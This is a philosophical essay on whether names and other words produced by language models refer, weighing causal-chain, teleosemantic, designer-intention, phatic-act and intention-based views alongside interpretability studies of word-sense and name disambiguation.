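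Hearts have a function but aren't about anything, so a function alone does not make something meaningful. Millikan adds that a meaningful thing performs its function by mapping onto the world. A honeybee's dance sends other bees to nectar because features of the dance correspond to the nectar's location. If there is no nectar at the location the dance indicates, the dance is wrong. Likewise, a declarative sentence gives people true beliefs by corresponding to a possible state of affairs, so it is true or false.

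None of this requires whoever produces a sentence to be in a particular mental state at the time. Grindrod holds that a word's "lineage", not its "mental luggage", accounts for its meaning on a given occasion. So a model's "Peano" refers if it belongs to the same lineage as ours. According to Grindrod, it belongs only if the word's stabilising function helps explain why it occurs this time.

People kept using "Peano" because it let them tell each other things about Peano, which explains why the name occurs where it does in the corpus. The corpus explains the model's weights, and the weights explain its output. The word's function can therefore help explain the output even though training rewards only good predictions. Grindrod acknowledges that the function explains people's use of the word differently, because people don't analyse an enormous history of a word before using it.

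The tracking disposition is essential to this explanation. In Millikan's theory, roughly, one thing reproduces another if the two are alike and a difference in the original would have made a matching difference in the copy. A trained model's use of a word meets this condition, since a different corpus would have led to a different use. But Grindrod requires more than copying. He thinks that if a program working with pairs of words produced "Peano", it would not do so because of the name's function, since it picks up too little of why people used the name where they did. Lederman and Mahowald accept that even randomly copied names refer. Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. The name's function helps explain why the pairs program has the word "Peano" at all, but not why the word is appropriate in a particular sentence. Explaining why the program has the word seems enough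 for derivative reference. Grindrod is interested in meaningful use that is not merely derivative, and it is reasonable to ask that an account of such use explain why the word is appropriate in its sentence.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that a causal link inherited from human language might not be enough for reference if the model has not itself acquired, through learning or selection, functions that involve the world. Pre-training selects for predicting words, which does not look like such a function. Grindrod agrees about pre-training, so he denies that a model's internal states are about things in the way that thoughts are. But he thinks words are different, because they had their functions before any model used them.

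His reply seems right about semantic reference, since a word on a photocopy can refer to Shakespeare without the photocopier having any function involving him. But as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, even if Grindrod is right, his argument gives no reason to attribute mental properties to models. Millikan's theory may also help explain how a model could use a word mistakenly, because things with functions can malfunction, and this might provide a standard for mistakes.

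### What the designers intended

Samuel Wheeler takes the idea of a proper function from Millikan but differs on where a function comes from. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he argues that ChatGPT gets its function from its designers, who intended it to produce true sentences in answer to questions. He compares ChatGPT to a thermostat whose display reads "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat has no intentions, but its makers designed it to display truths, and it does so when it works. In another example, Wheeler and his son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account. When the bank sends a message for "SAMUEL", the name refers to only one of them, although nobody at the bank had either of them in mind.

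Wheeler rejects Koch's claim that training adds a model to the chains of speakers. He says that the texts supply the model only with data about word sequences, just as philosophy books would supply only data to someone counting how often "and" occurs in them. He quotes ChatGPT's description of its own training in support, but this adds little, since by ChatGPT's account such descriptions only summarise published material, and Koch does not dispute that models learn by predicting words. The comparison with counting is also weaker than it looks, because a model, unlike someone counting words, goes on to produce them again in new sentences. If a photocopier can pass on a name by responding to ink, a process that responds to word sequences might do so too.

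Without the chains, Wheeler needs another way to connect a model's names to their bearers. He suggests that the model treats names as something like detailed descriptions, much as Searle thought people did. But then Kripke's objections to Searle apply to the model. If Schmidt had proved Gödel's theorem, "Gödel" in a chatbot's answer might refer to Schmidt while the same name in the user's question referred to Gödel. Wheeler could avoid this by saying that the designers intended the model to use names for whomever people use them for, but then the descriptions would no longer determine whom a name refers to.

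The designers' intention is also very general. The makers of a thermostat decide which display goes with which temperature, and Wheeler once told the bank who he was by filling in a form. The people who built ChatGPT, by contrast, need not have heard of Peano. If their intention covers him, that is because training made the model's use of "Peano" depend on the use of people who had heard of him. Wheeler accepts something like this when he imagines a "swamp-LLM", an exact duplicate of a language model that comes into existence by accident, without training on human text, and says that its outputs would not be true.

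This duplicate lacks both designers and training on human text, so it doesn't show which of them matters. Suppose instead that a program started by accident trains a model on human text. This case parallels the malfunctioning photocopier, and it seems just as wrong to say that the model's names refer to nobody. Now suppose that designers with the best intentions train a model on gibberish by mistake. Nothing it produces will refer to Peano. So the training seems to matter more for reference than the designers' intentions, even if those intentions are normally why the training happens.

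### Saying words without knowing what they mean

Green hopes to avoid both causal chains and functions by relying on a distinction from J. L. Austin's *How to Do Things with Words*. He needs only the *phatic act*, in which a speaker utters words as words of a certain language and in line with its grammar. As Green uses Austin's terms, someone who also knows what the words mean performs a *locutionary* act, and someone who commits herself to their content, as in a claim or a warning, performs an *illocutionary* act.

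Green argues that language models perform phatic acts and that their words, including names, have their standard meanings. Suppose he says the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, but aware that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. The sentence means that the dog is barking, so if the dog is barking, he has said something true. If dust on a countertop settled into the same shape, it would contain no words, because grammar would not have influenced where it fell. Grammar does influence what language models produce. Unlike Koch's argument, this one also covers words such as "all" and "must", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

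Koch replies that phatic acts need intentions too. Austin wrote that the speaker utters words "*as* belonging to" a certain vocabulary, and Koch takes this to mean that she intends them to belong to it. In one example he borrows, a competent English speaker coughs and the noise happens to sound exactly like "go", but she hasn't said the word. In another, an American soldier captured by Italian troops recites the one line of German he remembers, without understanding it, to pass as a German. Koch says the soldier performs a phatic act only if he intends the sounds to count as a German sentence.

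Neither example settles the matter. The cough is not a word, but it also has nothing to do with the speaker's knowledge of English. Somebody who says "go" in her sleep presumably doesn't intend to speak English either, yet it is natural to say that she said the word, because her knowledge of English produced it. The soldier does intend to speak German, but his line would still be German if he had picked it up from a song and didn't know what language it was in.

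Koch's other objection is more damaging. If he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and uses it in a grammatical sentence, he does not refer to someone he has never heard of who happens to have that name. Grammar makes the word a noun but doesn't determine whose name it is. Green could answer that a made-up word does not belong to the speaker's vocabulary. But then grammar is no longer enough, and Green has to say what makes a word belong to a speaker's vocabulary. In Green's own example, "mbwa" refers to dogs because he is repeating a word that Swahili speakers use for dogs, not because he is aware that it is a noun.

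For a language model, the natural answer is that "Peano" belongs to its vocabulary because it learned the name from people's use of it. Green would then be relying on the tracking disposition, which would make his account less independent of Koch's than he hoped. But he could also answer Koch's complaint about intentions. Koch holds that training can replace an intention to keep a name's reference, so Koch would need a special reason to deny that it can also replace an intention to speak English.

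## The view that a text-trained model only tracks word patterns

Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopied page is meaningful, because the copier preserves the meaning of what somebody wrote, but they deny that a language model does the same. They argue that a word has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have them. If they are right, "Peano" in a model's output does not refer to anyone, and the model's sentence containing the name is neither true nor false.

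### Intentions that nobody has to think about

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base part of their case for requiring intentions on ambiguous words such as "bat", but they also give an argument that covers words with only one meaning. Marks and sounds have meanings in English only because English speakers follow certain conventions, and another community could follow different ones for the same marks. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada and may be about a car in Britain. So something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions rather than another, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think it is her intentions, together with her beliefs about what her words mean.

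Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the required attitudes can be implicit, so the requirement doesn't exclude children, who talk well without any thoughts about conventions. On their account, someone has an implicit belief about a system if she has internal units that correspond to its parts and the properties of the units correlate with those of the parts. A speaker has implicit beliefs about her language by having concepts that match its words. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a woman says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she has a thought that contains her concept of the animal, the connection between that thought and what she says is her intention to talk about the animal.

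Lucy, their counterpart to Luke, learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable mathematics website. She defers to the site's author without explicit beliefs about the author. Her deference consists in three facts: she acquired a concept of Peano by reading the page, she can combine it with other concepts to form beliefs, and she is disposed to express those beliefs using the name. If she later called her pet aardvark "Peano", she would need a new concept, and that concept would explain her use of the name for the pet.

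These conditions are much easier to meet than Bratman's or Anscombe's because they do not require a model to be conscious, make plans or know what it is doing. The claim that models fail to meet even these conditions is therefore serious.

### What the model learns from

Hattiangadi and Schoubye first point out that models work with tokens, which are often not units of meaning. A common way to build a vocabulary is to start with single characters and repeatedly merge sequences that occur often. "Ea" may become a token because it is frequent in English, not because it means anything. The model then receives only numbers that identify tokens, and nothing in those numbers shows that they came from language rather than from the brain activity of a fish. During training, the model learns which tokens tend to follow which. So if it has any implicit beliefs or intentions, the beliefs are about correlations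 between tokens and the intentions are to predict tokens.

They contrast this with a New Yorker who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to NYU. She understands the two names, remembers which train to take and wants to give a true answer, so her beliefs about these places explain her words. They say a model has no memories of either place, only information about which tokens occur together. It also picks tokens partly at random. The New Yorker could word her answer in several ways and still express the same belief, whereas a model may give answers that contradict each other.

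Some of this matters less than they suggest. A model that might output either "Cuneo" or "Turin" as Peano's birthplace is unreliable about Peano, but it doesn't follow that the model uses his name in two ways. They also write that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word is used for, which is true of the input vector but not of the contextual representation. But their main point still holds. Everything in the weights of a model trained only on text, including whatever produces its contextual representations, is there because it helped predict some text from other text.

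Even if a model uses "and" in the right pattern, the pattern does not make the word join sentences unless the strings on either side already mean something. "And" is a natural candidate for a word that gets its meaning from its relations to other words, since it may mean what it does because of the inferences we make with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare these inferences to an AND gate, an electronic component whose output is 1 only when both its inputs are 1. The same pattern holds whether the ones and zeros stand for high and low voltages, bright and dim lights, or true and false sentences.

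If a model's outputs are meaningless, we need to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by treating them as if a competent speaker had produced them. When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bat", readers take the word to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and probably true. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) similarly treats a chatbot's output as a prop in a game of make-believe, from which people can still gain real knowledge.

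Stone and Stojnić object that explanations like these would imply that some human messages are illusions too. Suppose a doctor writes "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to his child but accidentally sends it to a nurse, who tests a patient at four. The nurse can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. So a message can have a meaning that its sender never intended to convey to its reader. But the doctor did intend to write English words with their usual meanings, so the example does not show that meaning requires no intention.

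### The missing intention in the chain

Mallory objects that chatbots do not intentionally repeat anyone's words. He bases this objection on David Kaplan's suggestion that a chain of speakers must consist of intentional repetitions, in which each speaker means to repeat a word that somebody else used. Mallory limits the objection to the chatbots that existed when he was writing and allows that later systems might be different.

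He also mentions an argument based on David Lewis's account of convention, on which you follow a convention only if you could have done otherwise. Driving on the left is a convention, unlike the beating of your heart. Koch says that a model can do without the intention to defer because it is not free to abandon the practices it was trained on. But by Lewis's standard, a system with no alternative is not following a convention.

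Stone and Stojnić answer that a model's output only has to accord with the conventions. A chess program's outputs count as chess moves even though the program does not intentionally follow the rules. But the rules of chess fully define what a bishop can do, whereas no one could learn who Peano was from the rules for combining English words. So a defender of models still has to explain how the output is connected to Peano.

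According to Ostertag, the connection Kripke describes requires intentions. Kripke occasionally spoke of a causal link between a name's first use and its use today, but when he described how a name passes from one person to the next, he wrote about what the receiver must intend. Ostertag calls the view that a word's history is enough by itself "naïve externalism", and he thinks this view makes Mandelkern and Linzen optimistic about models.

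Ostertag has a separate argument against naïve externalism. The history of the word "water" leads back to oxygen just as much as to H₂O, because every sample of H₂O contains oxygen. So the history cannot explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, and he argues that deference to experts does not explain this either.

This is a problem for theories of how words get their reference in the first place, but less of one for models. "Water" referred to H₂O long before anyone trained a model. Even an intention to use the word as other people do would distinguish H₂O from oxygen only by relying on what those people already refer to. A defender of models can rely on the same existing reference and look for a substitute for the intention. Ostertag accepts that there would be no obstacle in principle if models could have the right intentions, or if reference did not depend on deference, but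 he doubts whether either condition holds.

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler rejects Koch's substitute by comparing training to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books. Yet he also writes that the model has "implicitly internalized a semantics, a conception of the world, and inference", which is much more than a count could provide. His comparison raises a more worrying problem, which is that the count would be the same whatever the books meant.

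### The same texts in another language

Hattiangadi and Schoubye make this worry precise by imagining a community that writes the same strings as English speakers. Its language, English\*, has the same words and grammar as English but very different meanings. A model trained on its texts would plausibly learn the same weights as one trained on ours, and would respond to the same prompts with the same outputs.

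We can see why by treating training as a function,

W = F(T, S),

where W is the final weights, T is the text, and S is everything else that affects the calculation, such as the initial weights and the order in which the program goes through the text. What the words refer to can affect W only by affecting T or S. If we hold both fixed, the weights have to be the same, whoever "Peano" stands for.

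Hattiangadi and Schoubye use English\* to argue against Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are causally sensitive to intelligibility. The example does not quite work for that purpose, because it changes what the sentences mean without making them unintelligible. Speakers of English\* can understand the texts in their corpus and could also understand the model's output. The example is a better objection to the idea that training makes a model's use of a name follow whatever the name refers to.

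A corpus could differ from ours in its word patterns, in what its names refer to, or in both. If people had given Peano and Gödel each other's names, both would change. Texts would say that "Peano" proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and the name would refer to the man we call Gödel. If a different man had been named "Peano" and had lived exactly the life that Peano lived, people would have written the same sentences about him instead. This is what happens in English\*, but for a single name. If writers had spread a false story that Peano was born in Turin, the patterns would change, but the name would still refer to Peano.

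| Change | Trained model | Person who knows the name only from the texts | Person who knew its bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peano and Gödel have each other's names | Different weights and outputs | Different beliefs, different referent | Calls Gödel "Peano" |
| Another man lives Peano's life | Same weights and outputs | Same internal state, different referent | Remembers a different man |
| Texts wrongly say Peano was born in Turin | Different weights and outputs | A false belief, same referent | May know that the story is false |

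The model's weights change when the word patterns change, whether or not the name's reference does. So the model tracks source usage only insofar as that usage shows up in word patterns. This is a limit, because the patterns alone don't determine which man the name refers to, but it also applies to a person who knows the name only from reading.

### A reader in the same position

Suppose Luke had read his one-sentence article in the world where another man lived Peano's life, and that the page and everything in Luke's head had been the same. His "Peano" would have referred to the other man because, on Kripke's view, the name would have had a different source. But that gives us no reason to think that the actual Luke refers to nobody. A photograph of one identical twin is a picture of her, even though it would have looked the same if her sister had sat for it.

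Hilary Putnam made a similar point about "water". He imagined Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different substance, XYZ. A recent discussion of the example, *water and water on twin earth and the metaphysics of words*, explains that Putnam's speakers on the two planets are in identical psychological states but refer to different things. Mandelkern and Linzen use Twin Earth in their defence of models and say that the histories of words determine what they refer to "whether or not those histories are known or accessible". They wrote before Hattiangadi and Schoubye published the English\* example, but their remark suggests a reply to it. A model trained on English would produce English and a model trained on English\* would produce English\*, even if the two had the same weights.

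Photocopiers support this reply. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring*, their example, is meaningful. The copier would have produced the same marks if Carson had written the book in English\*. So a process can preserve meaning even if it is insensitive to differences in meaning that don't change the marks. An argument that a model does not preserve meaning has to rely on something else that distinguishes models from copiers, such as the fact that models produce new sentences.

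A sceptic can answer that Luke, unlike the model, intends to use "Peano" for whomever the article's author used it for. He has the same intention in both worlds, and it leads to different men because the authors were writing about different men. The model's weights are also the same in both worlds, but according to the sceptic nothing in them is directed at a source. This is a fair answer, but it makes English\* much less important to the argument, because the objection is now that the model lacks an intention, not that it would have had the same weights in the other community. Koch can then repeat that training connects the model to whichever texts it learned from, just as Luke's intention connects him to whichever article he read.

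The sceptic can also point out that Luke borrowed only one name, while the model has to borrow a whole language. Luke learned words such as "dog" and "red" partly by looking at things. If he had grown up speaking English\*, he would have learned them by looking at different things and would have been in a different internal state. So his case does not show that somebody could borrow the reference of every word at once. Baggio and Murphy (2024) make a related criticism of Mandelkern and Linzen in *On the referential capacity of language models*. They accept the argument from a word's history for a narrow class of expressions, but warn against generalising from it about reference in language models.

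Mandelkern and Linzen's Izzy, who has only ever known text on a screen, is a closer match for the model. He would presumably be in the same internal state if all his texts were in English\*, so anyone who relies on his case has to say that he would then mean something different by almost every word. This is consistent with Kripke's and Putnam's views, but it is harder to accept than the verdict about Luke. Our confidence that Izzy refers to Peano may depend on imagining that he already understands the other words on his screen, which is what the sceptic doubts about the model.

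### The part of the dispute that is empirical

Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions by what those intentions connect and explain, so experiments can help settle whether models have them. For the name "Peano", one would look for an internal unit that the model acquired from texts about Peano, that combines with other information, and that explains when the model produces the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that there is no such unit, mainly from how models process tokens and how developers train them. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* argues that we cannot determine what a model knows about meaning from its architecture, training objective or data alone, because that knowledge also depends on how the model's vectors are arranged. A model trained only to predict tokens might still have developed units for people and places, if those units improved its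 predictions.

A state that correlates with a person or place does not necessarily represent it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) sets out a stricter standard, on which a state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the system uses that information to succeed at its task, and the state can sometimes misrepresent the feature. Researchers can test whether a system uses the information by altering the state and observing the effect. In one experiment, researchers trained a separate program to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural from the activity of an older kind of language model. When they adjusted the activity the program had identified, the model made verbs agree with their subjects more accurately. A similar experiment on names would alter the supposed unit for Peano and check whether the model's sentences changed in the right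 way.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks findings about the internal workings of models already provide some indirect evidence of reference. Rhee agrees that a text-trained model learns from relations among words, but argues that these relations are traces of people's dealings with the world. Training turns the traces into numerical structures that affect what the model produces. On this view, a model could come to have a derivative kind of reference by tracking word patterns.

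The English\* case limits what any such experiment can show. A model trained on the other community's texts would contain the same structures, so examining them could not reveal whether they concern Peano or the man who lived Peano's life in the other world. Examining Lucy's brain could not reveal this either. When Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain her deference, they mention the page from which she acquired her concept. If a unit in a model met their other conditions, they would need to explain why the texts it came from could not play the same role. They could say that the unit is not a concept because the model has no beliefs for it to belong to, but that would bring back the disagreement about what beliefs are, which experiments alone cannot resolve.

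Mallory could accept all of these findings and still deny that chatbots' words mean anything. He treats what a network represents as a separate question from whether its output is meaningful. A parrot's brain may well represent things in its surroundings, but it does not follow that the parrot's words have any content. To answer him, one would have to find a unit for Peano inside a model and also show either that the unit makes the model's use of the name a repetition of earlier uses in the sense that matters for reference, or that reference does not require intentional repetition.

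## Which earlier usage a model follows when a name has many bearers

A pupil who hears about George Smith from her teacher, and intends to use the name as he does, follows one source, however many other George Smiths there are. A language model learns a name from many sources. Its corpus contains texts about many people called Muhammad, and "Tom Jones" may refer to a Welsh singer in one document and the hero of Henry Fielding's novel in another. During training, all these texts influence how the model uses the name. If nothing determines which text's usage a particular output continues, we can't say whom the name in that output refers to.

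Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a speaker's intention is needed to determine which earlier usage a word follows. In their example, Sita sees a sports bat in a window, mistakes it for the animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about the sports bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that what she said is false. If so, her word meant the animal, although the situation favoured the other reading. In a variant, Sita overhears the sentence without learning which kind of bat the speaker meant, and later reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window. Here the first speaker's intention determines what Sita's word means, and she may not know what she has reported.

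They argue that a model has no such intention, and that its internal states can't replace one, because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whatever the word is used for. They make a similar point about names in reply to Cappelen and Dever, who proposed that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of the information it received in training. Millions of people are called Muhammad, so there may be no dominant source. If the dominant source is a famous boxer, a model that tells some other Muhammad his credit score is referring to the boxer.

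### One vector or many

The claim about vectors is true of the input vector. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes a mathematical model on which a word's fixed vector is roughly an average of vectors for its separate senses, weighted by how often each occurs. For "bat", this would be

v(bat) ≈ p(animal) × v(bat, animal) + p(equipment) × v(bat, equipment).

Such an average can't show which kind of bat a particular sentence is about. If a language model used only that average, the objection would succeed.

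But the model's layers then add information from earlier positions, in a step called attention. In simplified form,

new h_i = h_i + Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij W h_j,

where h_i is the vector at position i, W is a grid of learned weights, and a_ij determines how much position j contributes to position i. The word "lamb" has the same input vector in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". The sum differs, though, because "marinated" and "friendly" have different vectors, so "lamb" leaves the first layer with a different contextual representation in each phrase.

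The sum covers only the current position and earlier ones. If "A bat is stuck in the window" is the whole input, nothing before "bat" suggests either meaning, and the words after it can't affect its representation. If the sentence follows a paragraph about caves, the representation can favour the animal. A whole sentence gets a single encoding only when it has no context, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye also write that it gets one irrespective of context.

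### Do the representations separate senses and bearers?

Any change in the earlier words changes a word's vector, so a difference between two vectors doesn't show that the model has separated two senses. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) tested three models with between 117 million and 32 billion weights. They took about 160 pairs of sentences that use the same word with unrelated meanings, such as "bear" for the animal and "bear" for enduring grief, and measured the distance between the word's two vectors at each layer. In the largest model, the median distance rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle ones, then fell to 0.42.

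These distances are hard to interpret because the paired sentences have few other words in common. As a control, the researchers compared "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" with "cat" in the reversed sentence and found much smaller distances, but those two sentences contain the same words. A better control would have compared "bear" in two unrelated sentences about the animal.

Their other experiment is more informative. They took a representation from one sentence of a pair, inserted it at the same position in the other, and let the model continue. When they did this in the middle layers, 66 to 79 per cent of the model's ten most likely next words matched those for the sentence the representation came from, compared with 23 to 34 per cent in the early layers. The figure for the late layers was about 95 per cent, but a high figure was expected there because the model has little left to compute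 before it predicts the next word.

The middle-layer result bears on Sita's case. When a representation from a sentence using one sense of the word was inserted into a context that suited the other sense, the model's predictions mostly followed the representation. So an internal state can outweigh the visible context, much as Sita's concept of the animal explains her sentence even though her hearers had good reason to think of sports equipment. The parallel is imperfect because the inserted state also carried other information about its original sentence.

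*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) includes the comparison that Scott and colleagues lacked. Each ambiguous noun in its data appears in four sentences, two for each sense, and people had rated how closely related the noun's meanings were in each pair of sentences. Rivière and Trott tested how well distances between a model's representations predicted these ratings. The smallest model's distances explained 15 per cent of the variation and the best model's 60 per cent, against 64 per cent for human raters. They also identified attention heads, the components that carry out the attention step, that connect "lamb" with "marinated". Disabling these heads clearly impaired the smallest model but had very little effect on a larger one, perhaps because its other heads do overlapping work.

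People who share a name may have nothing else in common, unlike the meat and the animal, which are related senses of one word. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested names directly, using about 160,000 sentences with a label for the bearer of each name. They gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the name's representation from the second copy, so that it could reflect words that come after the name. They then checked whether representations of the same bearer clustered together and apart from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, five models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names. The score for one of them, Llama-2 7B, rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at its eighth layer. Representations of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input and clearly separate by that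 layer.

Before measuring this, the researchers compressed each representation to 20 numbers, using the labels to find the numbers that best separate the bearers. The scores therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model relies on it. To test whether the model uses the information, they inserted a representation into a question asking which of two things it referred to. The model answered correctly about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is better evidence, but their example is San Diego and San Francisco, which don't share a name.

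### Three George Smiths

Two men called George Smith have won Nobel Prizes. One was a physicist who helped invent the light sensor used in early digital cameras. The other is a chemist who developed phage display, a way of making viruses carry chosen proteins on their surface.

Suppose a user says she is writing about the sensors in early digital cameras and asks what George Smith contributed. The model replies that he invented one of these sensors with Willard Boyle. In the corpus, words about cameras and sensors occur near the physicist's name, so their presence in her message moves the model's representation of "George Smith" toward the representations that texts about him produce. The reply continues the use of the name in those texts.

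The context only selects which earlier *use* the model continues, and the history of that use determines the bearer, so this is not a return to the description theory. If Boyle had secretly done all the work, the model would have said something false about Smith.

Suppose a bank's software gives a model a customer's record and prompts it to write a letter, and the model writes "Dear George Smith, your credit score is 640". No text in the training corpus mentions this customer. The model takes the name from the record, where the bank's staff used it for him. This example is a good objection to Cappelen and Dever's principle, which refers only to information received in training, but not to an account on which a model can also borrow a name from its input.

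Finally, suppose a program randomly combines common first names and surnames and sends the model the request "Write a sentence about the scientist George Smith". The model writes "George Smith won a Nobel Prize", which is true of both men. If a person had typed the request with the chemist in mind, the model's words could have inherited her reference, as Sita's report inherits the meaning of what she overheard. But here nobody had anyone in mind. If the model goes on to mention phage display, we will take the sentence to be about the chemist, though that continuation may have depended on a random choice among likely words. An experiment might show that the model's representation of the name already favoured the chemist. If it favoured neither man, nothing made the sentence about one rather than the other, whereas a person who wrote it would normally have been thinking of one of them.

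### Famous bearers and mixed-up ones

When the context gives little indication of which bearer is meant, models tend to pick the one that appears most often in their training data. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's judgements of the popularity of people and things matched their frequency in its training data more closely than their popularity on Wikipedia.

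This default can override a weak clue. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, gave six models 49 names that could stand for a company or for something else, and asked for a property that only one of the two has. The models chose the right reading 85 per cent of the time when they already favoured it, and 75 per cent when they did not. When asked for the gender of "Amazon", one model replied that a company has no gender. The boxer objection is partly right about such cases, but the model's "Amazon" still had a bearer, even though the model had followed the wrong source.

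Those models are now old, and the question gave them only one clue. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a whole passage and a list of up to 16 possible bearers of a name in it, each with a description. In some tests, the name had a more famous bearer than the correct one. The best combination of search system and model scored 88.5 out of 100, and some of the errors occurred because the search had left the correct bearer off the list. However, choosing from a list is easier than continuing an earlier usage of a name without one.

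People have defaults for whom a name refers to, too. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of when models should ask what a user means, excludes names with one overwhelmingly dominant bearer because asking which bearer the user meant would be unnatural. Such a default is often part of the usage the model is supposed to follow.

Following two uses at once is worse. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about different people with the same name, such as Michael Jordan, and asked questions like where Michael Jordan was educated. The models often merged facts about different people. If an answer gives the basketball player's college and a computer scientist's doctorate as one man's education, it is hard to say which man the answer is about.

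### Chemists' water and everyone's

Selecting a source is also a problem for common nouns. Ostertag asks whose use of "water" ordinary speakers are supposed to defer to. It can't be the whole community's, because they would be deferring to themselves. Chemists seem a better choice if they apply the word only to pure H₂O, but they also ask for a glass of water, so other people would have to defer only to what chemists say in scientific exchanges. Ostertag doubts that anyone who explains reference without appealing to speakers' beliefs and abilities can say what makes speakers defer to exactly those uses. Chemists' use of the word varies even at work. In an example he cites from Michael Weisberg, a chemist who needs warm water to heat a reaction will accept the usual mixture of isotopes, but would mean something more specific in an experiment that is sensitive to isotopes.

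A corpus contains all these uses. Context can help a model follow the recipe's use in one place and the isotope study's in another, but it does not give experts' usage any special authority. In a casual conversation about trees, a model will tend to use "beech" as casual writers do, even if they often misapply it. But those writers have already deferred to experts, so a model that continues their use can inherit its reference without working out who the experts are.

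Mandelkern and Linzen considered a related worry before Ostertag published his reply to them, when a reviewer suggested that a model belongs to many speech communities because its training data are so diverse. They agreed, and accepted that this might make the reference of its words highly indeterminate, but added that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale. This is reasonable for "water", since perhaps nothing settles exactly which mixtures of isotopes the word covers, whoever uses it. It is less convincing for names, because people seldom use a name when nothing settles which of two men they mean.

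So context does much of what a borrower's intention does in selecting a source, but it depends on differences in what people have written. An intention to use a name as one's source did picks out that source however similar the other bearers are. Suppose two wool merchants called George Smith lived in the same town, and each is mentioned in a different parish register. A historian who has read one register refers to the man in it, even if nothing she could say would distinguish him from the other. For a model trained on both registers, there may be nothing to tie its "George Smith" to either man unless one of the registers is in its input. If nothing does, the name in its output probably has no determinate bearer, but this gives us no reason to doubt that "George Smith" refers to the physicist in the conversation about cameras.

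## Whether departing from source usage counts as a mistake

A model can follow the right earlier usage of a name and later depart from it, for example by writing "Peano" to mean a proof trick. It may have misused the mathematician's name, or it may have started a new use of the word. If Luke did this by accident, he would clearly have made a mistake, because his standard is his article's use of the name. He meant to use the name as the article did and would want to correct himself. The model's tracking disposition is only a tendency, and a tendency can fail to show itself without any mistake, as when a river that usually stays in its bed floods.

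This question is separate from whether a model's sentences can be false. If "Peano" in "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" refers to Peano, the sentence is false whoever or whatever produced it. In *Denotation Without Answerability*, the blogger anotherpanacea argues that a model's sentences can be about the world, and can fail to match it, although the model does not have to answer for them. The essay discusses a lawyer whose brief cited a legal case that a model had made up. She had to answer for the citation because she practised law. It is harder to say what would make a use of a *word* incorrect rather than just unusual.

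### Kripke's argument against dispositions

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke set out an argument that he found in the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Imagine that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic now suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different function, *quus*:

- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
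- x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. If you meant quus by "plus" and want to go on using the word as before, you should have answered 5. Kripke agrees that it is crazy to suggest you meant quus, but if the suggestion is false, some fact about you should make it false.

An obvious candidate is that you were disposed to answer 125 all along. Kripke had three objections to this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains in detail. First, your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, you are also disposed to make errors. A child who always forgets to carry will answer 28 when you ask her for 19 plus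 19. If her dispositions determined what she meant, she would be computing some other function correctly, not adding badly. Third, a disposition concerns what you will say, but Kripke held that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," so what you mean by "plus" bears on what you should say.

Philosophers have tried to defend dispositional accounts of meaning. Simon Blackburn pointed out that a glass is disposed to break even in places it will never reach, such as Alpha Centauri, and suggested that a person can likewise have dispositions regarding numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass could be just as it is now on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need an enormous brain to add those numbers, and what she would do with such a brain is little evidence of her present dispositions. Jared Warren dealt with errors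 by considering how people answer when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. But this description doesn't rule out that a clear-headed person who answers 125 might mean quus and be making a mistake. To rule that out, Warren would apparently have to specify that she means addition, which is what the disposition was supposed to explain.

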